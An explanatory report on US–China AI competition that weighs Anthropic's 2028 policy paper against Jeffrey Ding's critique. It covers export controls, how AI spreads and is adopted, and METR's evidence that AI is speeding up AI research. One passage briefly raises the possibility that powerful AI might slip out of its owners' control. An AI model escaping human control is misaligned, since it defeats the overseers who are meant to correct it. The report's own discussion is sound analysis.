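# US–China competition in AI: how soon, how fast capabilities spread, and who gains from using them

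## What the dispute is about

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Since October 2022 the American government has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in order to slow Chinese work on AI, and politicians of both parties describe the two countries as rivals in a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators from the same Senate hearing in May 2025. The Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China".

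The case for urgency has several steps, and experts disagree about nearly all of them. They disagree about how soon AI will be powerful enough to shift the balance between states, how far ahead the American companies are, and how long a country needs to turn better AI into a richer economy or a stronger military. The fullest recent case for urgency is *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered it about two weeks later with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* in his newsletter, ChinAI.

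### Models, training and compute

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. GLM 5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released in the summer of 2026, has 744 billion of them, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and computers compare the prediction with the real text and adjust the weights slightly to improve the next one. They repeat this over a large part of the internet. In post-training, the model practises particular tasks, such as fixing faulty code, and learns from the attempts that succeed.

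Both stages take compute, the computing power of specialised chips that run by the thousand in data centres. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. Running a finished model for its users, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. Developers in a country short of chips can therefore train less and serve fewer customers.

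A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. People usually measure the gap between the two countries by how many months earlier the leading country had a model as good as the follower's best model today. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of Congress that the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more".

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter these open-weight models. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Most leading American models are closed, and many leading Chinese ones are open-weight. This difference affects whether a government can cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos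 5. According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic suspended both for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot. The government lifted the order on 30 June. No government could do the same to a widely copied open-weight model, because the copies are on machines that the developer does not control. Anthropic regards this as a danger, since users can also remove the developer's safeguards.

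Terms for future AI are less precise. Transformative AI means AI able to change economies and the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution, but writers differ on how capable it would have to be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", which is close to what others call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. American officials have recently added to the confusion. When BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, announced new rules in November 2026, it wrote of "super intelligence" chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* had to explain that this means what is commonly called AI. The rules cover chips that exist now and have no special connection with machines smarter than any human.

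### Two meanings of "diffusion"

The word "diffusion" causes the most confusion. Ding uses it to mean the spread of a technology through a country's own firms, public services and armed forces. In trade policy, as in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, it refers to the movement of chips across borders. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a note by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, explains that the rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, also had foreign markets in mind. For him, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack".

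In this report, *cross-border diffusion* means the spread of AI capabilities from developers in one country to developers in another, through published research, open weights, researchers who change employers, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). *Adoption* means the use of AI by a country's firms, people, government and military.

Cross-border diffusion determines how long a lead lasts, and adoption determines how much advantage it gives while it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that American models are nine months ahead and that each country needs ten years to put a new generation of AI fully to use, at a steady rate. At any moment in those years, the United States would be nine months out of 120 further along, or 7.5 percentage points, which is only a small advantage. If full use took three weeks instead, the United States would have the whole capability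 for more than eight months before China had any of it, which could decide a war.

The two countries may also differ in speed. If China needed eight years where the United States needed ten, China would finish fifteen months earlier despite its late start. This is why an alleged Chinese talent for putting AI to work matters so much to the American debate, and why Anthropic itself concedes that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in the quality of models. (The example holds the nine months fixed. If AI systems come to speed up the research that produces their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, a small lead might grow.)

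### Four claims in a chain

Stripped of its details, the case for urgency runs like this:

1. Transformative AI is a few years away.
2. The United States has a lead, which it could extend or lose.
3. A lead, or the loss of one, soon turns into economic and military power.
4. So the American government must act now.

Anthropic's paper contains all four steps, but the argument is older. In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu describes three ideas that became popular among Washington policy people after ChatGPT's release in late 2022: "short timelines" (AGI is imminent), "fast takeoffs" (it will arrive suddenly) and "decisive strategic advantage" (whoever gets there first dominates for good). These are stronger versions of the same steps.

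The claim that transformative AI is near is a forecast. AI companies and outside forecasters disagree about it, and much depends on whether recursive self-improvement is really under way.

The American lead can be measured, at least in principle, but researchers disagree about which tests to trust, how many advanced chips China can make, buy, smuggle or rent, and how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, complains that people in Washington confuse the quality of models with what goes into them (talent, electricity, data) and what comes out of them (sales, popularity, use in industry). China can then appear to be "catching up" because of its electricity supply, even while its models remain months behind.

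The argument depends most on the claim that a lead in AI brings power, which is also the step that authors most often pass over quickly. Brands (2025) opens *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* with the observation that the country that sets the pace in an era's key technologies tends to set its rules. "Sets the pace" could mean inventing the technology first or using it best, and a reader can agree under one meaning and disagree under the other. Ding's objection to Anthropic is about this difference. The relevant evidence comes from the history of electricity and similar technologies, surveys of who uses AI today, comparisons of how Chinese and American institutions absorb new tools, and the record of AI in war and hacking, where the claims about speed are boldest.

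The call to act now covers two different policies. One is to widen the American lead, chiefly through export controls, which restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. The other is pacing, a deliberate slowdown at the frontier to leave time for safety work. Amodei connected the two in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), arguing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. On this view, a country can either use its lead to make time for safety work or keep it for security. The Internet Governance Project sees a plain contradiction in asking for global restraint on AI while treating China as an adversary to shut out.

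A person can reject the forecast that AGI is imminent and still want to beat China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, thinks that talk of AGI arriving soon has done harm by drawing attention away from other things, and that events have all but refuted it. If AGI is not near, there is less reason to deny China chips and more reason to sell American products everywhere, which is roughly what Sacks recommended. A person's view of how soon AGI will arrive therefore strongly influences which hawkish policy they favour.

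### Who takes part

The American companies that matter most in this dispute are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their Chinese competitors include start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, Z.ai) and much larger firms such as Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance. They compete for the same customers. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, put the price of a million tokens (fragments of words) of output in autumn 2026 at $3.96 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's warnings about Chinese AI may be right, but the company would also gain if American rules hampered cheaper rivals. Nvidia, which designs the most sought-after chips, has the opposite interest because it would sell more chips without export controls, which it has called "misguided".

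In Washington, BIS writes the export controls, but its policy does not always match that of the rest of the government. On 2 June 2026 an executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its controls on the two Claude models. Beijing has a plan for AI dating from 2017 and a newer programme, the AI+ Initiative, to bring AI into the rest of the economy. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are pursuing this practical use of AI rather than AGI, although the heads of some Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI.

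Research institutes supply most of the numbers. Much of the talk of "months behind" is based on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score per model. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND have supplied analysis and policy ideas. Liu reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy funded both and has close links with Anthropic. She also discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, so one foundation funds several sides of the debate. Academic critics such as Ding have fewer commercial ties. Ding adds, with some bitterness, that many people who could have criticised Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to.

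### How the race idea reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used these fears to their advantage. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed chip controls the following year.

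The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, arguing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) endorses this judgement. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces, he adds that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Liu's article draws on a paper she wrote with him, so it is not independent support for his view. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies only that Beijing is sprinting towards one decisive machine. China does compete in AI, and in October 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Some promoters of the race story profit from it, which is a good reason to check their claims but does not show that the claims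 are false.

The main events so far:

- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts further rounds in 2023 and 2024.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a strong open-weight model, on the day Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
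- Summer 2025: Washington publishes an AI Action Plan with the tagline "Winning the Race", as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes, and China brings out its own plan within weeks.
- October 2025: Trump and Xi agree a trade truce in Busan.
- January 2026: The Commerce Department says that it will review licences for certain advanced chip exports to China case by case.
- May 2026: Anthropic publishes its paper, and Ding replies.
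- June 2026: The controls on the two Claude models are, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), the first on a frontier model itself.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to date; 1,324 employees of AI companies sign a letter that asks for the means to pace AI development.
- September 2026: Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier".
- November 2026: BIS extends the chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A summit in Shenzhen ends without an extension of the Busan truce, which, writes Miller, in *The chip war’s next battleground*, runs out in January.

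## The argument of Anthropic's 2028 paper and the case against it

Anthropic published its paper on 14 May 2026, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip licences and access to cloud computing. The timing was deliberate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The paper is advocacy, and the steps of its argument do not come in order. Put in order, they are:

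1. Transformative AI will have arrived by 2028. Anthropic's phrase for it is a "country of geniuses in a data center". In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei described millions of copies of a model working at superhuman speed, with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.
2. The country that builds the best systems gets first use of them in war and espionage, and its political system shapes the rules for everyone else.
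3. The Chinese Communist Party would use that position for military gain and for repression. Dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and AI could do that work instead.
4. The two countries compete on four fronts: intelligence (the quality of their models), domestic adoption, global distribution (whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on) and resilience (political stability while AI upends the economy). Intelligence matters most, because better models also win users.
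5. Compute decides intelligence. Talent and data are useless to a developer without enough chips, while a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so finds better algorithms too.
6. America and its allies have far more compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have talent, but they stay within months of the frontier only because they also smuggle or rent American chips and distil American models.
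7. If Washington closes both routes, it may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If it does not, China will have nearly equal models in 2028 and may get more out of them.

Anthropic concludes that Washington must act this year. The paper's first recommendation is to stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and the remaining sales of chipmaking equipment. The second is to punish distillation and restrict Chinese access to American models. The third is to promote American AI abroad.

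The paper gives little attention to two of its four fronts, resilience and adoption. Anthropic defers discussion of resilience. It promises in the summary to speed up adoption in the democracies, but the recommendation meant to do this is about exports, so none of the recommendations would help an American hospital or factory use AI.

### The two scenarios

In the first scenario, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a much better model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find customers only in a few autocracies, American networks become harder to hack, and Washington can press Beijing for concessions on trade and AI safety.

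In the second, Chinese models are a few months behind, but China has put AI to use faster, and this shifts the balance of power towards Beijing. Chinese military hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the poorer parts of the world, with older chips and models that are cheap and good enough. (In the introduction to the paper, Anthropic has the Chinese companies "even overtaking America". The scenario itself does not go that far.)

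Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, or point out how close its second scenario is to the present. It estimates today's American lead at "at least several months", and in that scenario the lead is still a few months. The scenario is bad because AI is much more powerful by then and China adopts it faster, rather than because the lead has shrunk. In its analysis, Anthropic treats faster Chinese adoption as a possibility that could make up for weaker models, but in the scenario it assumes this adoption has happened. The only support it gives is Beijing's AI+ Initiative, and the Trump administration promotes adoption too.

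The deadline has a similar problem. Anthropic warns that the word "race" gives "the false impression that there is a finish line", yet it calls 2026 a "breakaway opportunity" and writes that this year's decisions will determine the future of transformative AI. If the contest has no end, a country that is behind in 2028 can recover by 2032, unless an early lead makes it easier to get further ahead. Anthropic believes it does, because more compute yields better algorithms and better models help to build their successors. The deadline therefore depends on recursive self-improvement, for which the paper contains almost no evidence. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost twenty times as many security bugs in a month as their 2025 average. That is impressive evidence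 that the model can find bugs, but not that it can help to build a better model.

### The same argument in January 2025

Sixteen months earlier, DeepSeek's cheap and capable models had led many people to conclude that export controls were failing. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, so a country with few chips stays behind. Suppose a model trained for $1 million can solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, one trained for $10 million 40%, and one trained for $100 million 60%. If training becomes twice as efficient, the 40% model costs only $5 million, but companies still spend $10 million or more to train a smarter one, because smarter models are worth so much. He estimated that DeepSeek had matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost to be expected from the normal fall in prices.

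He expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and thought it would take millions of chips. If China could get them, the world would be "bipolar", with such AI in both countries. If not, it would be "unipolar", at least for a time. Since AI can help build better AI, that lead might become lasting.

Amodei argued that a bipolar world would not be a stalemate, because even at parity "China could direct more talent, capital, and focus to military applications". Combined with its industrial base, this might give China a commanding lead in everything. He offered no evidence for the claim, but without it, equal models would give China no lead, and the case for preventing parity would be much weaker. The 2028 paper relies in the same way on the claim that China could adopt AI faster, but applies it to the whole economy as well as the armed forces.

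Otherwise the argument has changed considerably. In 2025 Amodei thought that smugglers could bring in tens of thousands of chips but were unlikely to bring in millions, because $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide. The 2028 paper calls evasion "an open secret" and cites a prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers, as well as Chinese companies' use of data centres in South-East Asia, which was legal at the time. In 2025 Amodei took no position on distillation and praised DeepSeek's engineers for real innovations. By 2026 distillation had become one of the argument's two main explanations for China's progress.

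The aim has also grown. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he wanted to prevent authoritarian states from gaining military dominance, and that everybody should benefit from AI. In the 2026 paper's good scenario, Chinese AI companies have also lost nearly all their foreign markets. But the hope of keeping powerful AI out of China altogether has shrunk to a lead of one or two years. This partly addresses a Chinese engineer's rebuttal of the 2025 essay, which appears in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* and argues that export controls might change the pace of the competition but would not give anyone a monopoly.

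### Ding's seven assumptions

Ding's reply in ChinAI attributes seven unfounded assumptions to the paper. Some of them are closer to Anthropic's text than others:

| Assumption, according to Ding | What Anthropic wrote | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transformative AI is two years away, so only actions in that window will decide the contest | Arrival by 2028; decisions "this year" will determine AI's future; but the contest is "ongoing" | Mostly |
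| 2. New capabilities diffuse almost immediately | Military capabilities reach the field in "weeks, not years"; no speed given for the economy | Yes for the military, by implication for the rest |
| 3. With models of similar quality, China will win on adoption | A possibility in the analysis, a fact in the second scenario | Half |
| 4. There are only two scenarios | The two are "hypothetical" and "potential" | Not literally |
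| 5. The Communist Party would have had first access to a Chinese Mythos | The same, almost word for word | Yes |
| 6. Chinese developers depend on large-scale distillation | Distillation, along with talent and evasion of chip controls | Partly |
| 7. A neck-and-neck race discourages responsible AI | The same, with "could" and "likely" | Yes |

In the second row, Ding writes about technology in general, while the passage he quotes concerns targeting, hacking and drone swarms. His broader wording is reasonable because in Anthropic's first scenario, AI has already transformed finance and healthcare by 2028 and is driving "unprecedented economic growth", which would require firms to adopt it within about two years. Ding is doubtful because earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armies.

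On the third assumption, he cites Amodei's 2025 essay as well as the paper. The essay supports him better, because in it Amodei called the Chinese advantage likely. Ding believes the opposite, that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

He partly concedes the fifth point. Chinese regulations on software vulnerabilities may require developers to share with the government what a model like Mythos finds. He quotes a study that found it unclear whom the rules cover and doubtful that the responsible ministry could handle the volume of reports. This defence is weak, because a one-party state that badly wanted a company's model would probably get it regardless of the regulations. He objects to the sixth point on the grounds that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims of pirating half a million books is in no position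 to complain about copying. That may be true, but it is irrelevant to how much Chinese developers distil.

Ding, a former evangelical Christian, compares Anthropic's beliefs to religious dogma throughout, which is entertaining but adds nothing to the argument. His complaint that Anthropic expresses no doubt and does not engage with counter-arguments is only partly fair. Anthropic admits that estimates of the American lead are uncertain, and it answers two objections to export controls. The first is that they will help China build a rival chip industry, for which Anthropic sees little evidence. The second is that scarcity will make Chinese developers more inventive, to which Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes compute. But Anthropic does not discuss how slowly earlier technologies spread, which is Ding's main reason for doubt.

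### The scenarios that Anthropic left out

Ding considers the choice between "democratic" and "authoritarian" AI a false one. He says in ChinAI that with unlimited time he would sketch likelier scenarios. He doesn't do so there, but some are easy to construct. Transformative AI might not arrive by 2028. Chinese models might stay close while Chinese firms are slow to use them, as Ding's own work roughly predicts. Or Washington might tighten the controls and find in the 2030s that it had pushed China into building its own chip industry.

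In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's later essay on pacing, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Anthropic expects such an advantage to deter aggression, but a government that sees its rival about to gain one might act first. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. The AI does what its owners want in both of Anthropic's scenarios, and it is odd that a company that has warned about loss of control for years left that possibility out.

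Anthropic could answer that the scenarios illustrate a direction and were not meant as a complete list. It could argue that the United States is better off with a long lead than a short one, however fast China adopts AI and whenever transformative AI arrives. The case for lengthening the lead would then not depend on how many scenarios the paper describes.

That answer would work if a longer lead had no drawbacks, but Ding says controls may speed up China's chip industry, move supply chains out of the reach of later controls, and make cooperation on safety harder. If AI transforms the balance of power in 2028, these drawbacks matter little, because most of them come later. But if it takes until the late 2030s, they may well outweigh the benefit, since China will have had ten years to replace American chips. The paper leaves out the scenarios in which the drawbacks have time to appear, so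 the omission does favour Anthropic's advice.

### American chips and Chinese models

In both of Anthropic's scenarios, an American "stack" competes worldwide with a Chinese one. A stack is everything needed to deliver AI, from the chips and data centres through the software and models to the finished product.

Ding calls this fanciful. Perplexity, an American start-up that sells an AI search engine, lets its subscribers choose Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It previously offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that had been further trained to remove the censorship. Ding could have cited the paper's own examples of Alibaba and ByteDance, which train their best models on American chips.

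But it is easier to withhold chips than an open-weight model. Moonshot cannot take Kimi away from Perplexity, which can run its own copy, whereas a Chinese developer who needs next year's Nvidia chips has to keep buying, smuggling or renting them. Export controls work because the stacks are mixed. If China had a complete stack of its own, Washington would have nothing to withhold. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the recommendation on chips. It is a stronger objection to the idea of exporting an American stack that carries "democratic principles" with it, because a Brazilian firm could rent an American data centre and run Kimi there.

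The export recommendation also conflicts with the other two. William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce who ran American export controls, describes the conflict in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. One camp wants to keep the best technology at home, while another wants to "flood the zone" with it so that nobody buys Chinese technology. Reinsch thinks both are wrong, because strict controls drive buyers to other suppliers, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites, and generous exports leak to China. Anthropic wants strict controls on China and generous exports to everyone else, which is consistent in principle but requires officials who can tell the customers apart. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to make such a distinction for two of Anthropic's own models, and customers worldwide lost access, which gave any foreign company choosing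 a supplier that month a good reason to consider a Chinese one.

### Whether exported AI changes a country's politics

In the 1990s and 2000s, many Americans expected the internet to spread democracy. Ding accuses Anthropic of the same mistake in reverse, quoting two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller. They point out that the existing internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. They conclude that a state-controlled internet on the Chinese model should be just as unlikely to increase repression in countries whose governments have not already embraced authoritarianism.

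The last condition matters because Anthropic's main worry is about governments that *have* embraced it. A dictator can use an automated surveillance system to watch people with fewer police, without absorbing any Chinese values from it. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data to watch people on a scale that human officers could not manage. It adds that Chinese exports of such technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere. Yoo and Mueller's argument does not address this worry. It does work against the wider claim that the country with the best AI will set the world's political norms, which Anthropic asserts without explaining how it would happen.

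Even the narrower worry only modestly supports the policy. The surveillance in Xinjiang did not need a frontier model. If a 2028 model makes automated repression possible, a lead of 12 to 24 months means Beijing gets the equivalent in 2029 or 2030. That delay has some value for the people who would suffer the repression. To prevent it, the United States would have to stay ahead and also find a defence in the meantime.

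### What Anthropic stands to gain

Chinese state media concentrated on motive. The staff reporters who wrote Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) found three commercial aims in the paper: to make Anthropic look superior by belittling Chinese work, to get Washington to hobble its competitors, and to win markets abroad. They noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year. They also cited a price comparison in which its models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. (The autumn prices in Global Times, for newer models, imply a ratio of about five.)

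The charge is easy to support, because each of the three recommendations would help Anthropic sell more or face less competition. American as well as Chinese critics make it. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* calls the safety rules that Amodei favours "barriers to entry", since a large company can afford to comply with them but a ten-person start-up cannot. Yao Xu and Guo Borui make a similar point in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic already pays for the kind of testing it wants the law to require, so the law would mostly burden others.

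They also consider the June order on Anthropic's models and conclude that an alliance with the state can backfire on a company. That is right, but the order is weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because Anthropic did not ask for it. The consistency of Amodei's position since at least January 2025 is better evidence. A Chinese summary of a Guardian article, 观察者网's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026) (roughly, "'China must not catch up': American AI giants grow more hawkish"), allows for both motives, describing the industry's fear of China as serving its economic interests and also reflecting a hawkish outlook with deep roots in Silicon Valley.

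Motive cannot settle the dispute, because both sides have something to gain. Nvidia profits from weaker export controls, and Chinese state newspapers have an obvious interest in them too. Anthropic also argues from motive when it dismisses Chinese claims that the controls are futile as attempts to influence Washington. Its own interests matter most where outsiders cannot check its claims. Only Anthropic can inspect the accounts that it alleges Chinese companies opened under false names to distil Claude, so its figures on them deserve more caution than its claims about Huawei's production plans, which anyone can study.

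### Recursive self-improvement

The sharpest criticism of Ding came in a comment under the ChinAI post, from a reader who had got a lot out of his book on technology and great powers. The reader objected that Ding does not take seriously the prospect that AI will improve massively in a short time, and that apart from one sentence he dismisses recursive self-improvement.

Ding grants that AI might differ from electricity if it speeds up its own development. He then describes an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code. Their work became designing environments for AI agents, setting the agents' incentives and building ways to monitor them. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Ding argues that if three engineers at an AI company had to reorganise this much, an entire economy or army will need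 a long time to adapt.

This is a good argument about adoption, but it doesn't settle how fast capability will grow. Recursive self-improvement would need only a few AI companies to reorganise themselves, and they are the organisations most able and most eager to do so. The American lead could then grow from months to years while banks and armies were still working out how to use last year's model. Anthropic's deadline would then make sense even if Ding is right about everything else, because a country that fell behind in 2028 might never catch up. The lead need not be permanent, since slow adoption would still give China time to steal models, distil them or build its own chips. But Ding would need a reason to think that progress inside the companies will not accelerate, and the example of one team's untidy Fridays is weak evidence for that.

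## How soon transformative AI could arrive

Anthropic and Ding seem to disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, partly because they are talking about different events. A forecast of 2028 could refer to the year a company first has such a system, the year customers can first use it, or the year it changes the balance of power between countries. These events may be years apart.

Companies often keep a new model to themselves for a while. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. It found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At such times, the best model in the world may be one that no outsider can test. Once a model is released, banks, hospitals and armies still have to reorganise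 their work around it.

Amodei forecasts when such AI will exist, but he moves quickly from its existence to its effect on national power. "Presumably, that does a lot of things to national power," he said of his country of geniuses in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Ding focuses on when that effect will come, and suggests it might take ten years or more.

Both could be right, because a company could train transformative AI in 2028 without the balance of power shifting until 2038. But Ding also ridicules the idea that such AI will exist soon, and the evidence on that has to come from inside the AI companies.

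### METR's time horizons

METR gives models a large set of tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, however long the model takes.

Time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models can complete, have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published a new version of the measurement on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks of about a work week, and that the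 doubling time is 3.6 months. At that rate, models would complete ten-week tasks by November 2027 and tasks of about two working years by the end of 2028.

A test made of short tasks can't distinguish a model that can do week-long tasks from one that can do month-long tasks, because both solve nearly everything on it. METR therefore added much longer tasks, but their human completion times are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the newest figures are less reliable than the older ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the measurement problem in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

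METR's results may also depend on which tasks it can score. Reinforcement learning, the practice stage of training, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. METR's update included some tasks that need judgement instead, and the models did badly on them. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

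Even the most impressive recent result is on a task where answers can be checked. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. If the proof holds up, it is a major achievement, but a model could do this and still be poor at deciding which experiment to run next.

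### AI research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since Anthropic's May paper, better evidence has appeared that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The researchers saw internal test scores, data on computing power and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

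The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and it tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. People still direct the research and use the models mostly as assistants.

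The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR raises further doubts, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But automating more research tasks could soon make two an underestimate.

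Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR rightly gave these answers very little weight. People answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it also judged that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small.

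More seriously, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help competitors go faster, which is plausible. But the redactions include the analysis behind the METR conclusion that matters most for a forecast of runaway progress. METR concluded, without much confidence, that it saw no major bottleneck to further acceleration in the next twelve months. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company whose product improves itself is attractive to investors.

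In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI measures something closer to daily work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave the estimated share of real research tasks at the company that agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) complete on their own:

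| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI's researchers evidently still find them valuable. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff.

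Whether this amounts to recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. OpenAI uses the term for any process in which AI speeds up the development of future AI, and in that sense it has begun. The Indian Express uses it only for a system that designs its successor without any human help, and nobody has reported one. Anthropic's deadline depends on something in between, a speed-up that keeps growing because each generation of models helps more than the last. METR's doubling could be the start of that, or a one-time move to a faster but steady pace.

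### Forecasts that say 2027

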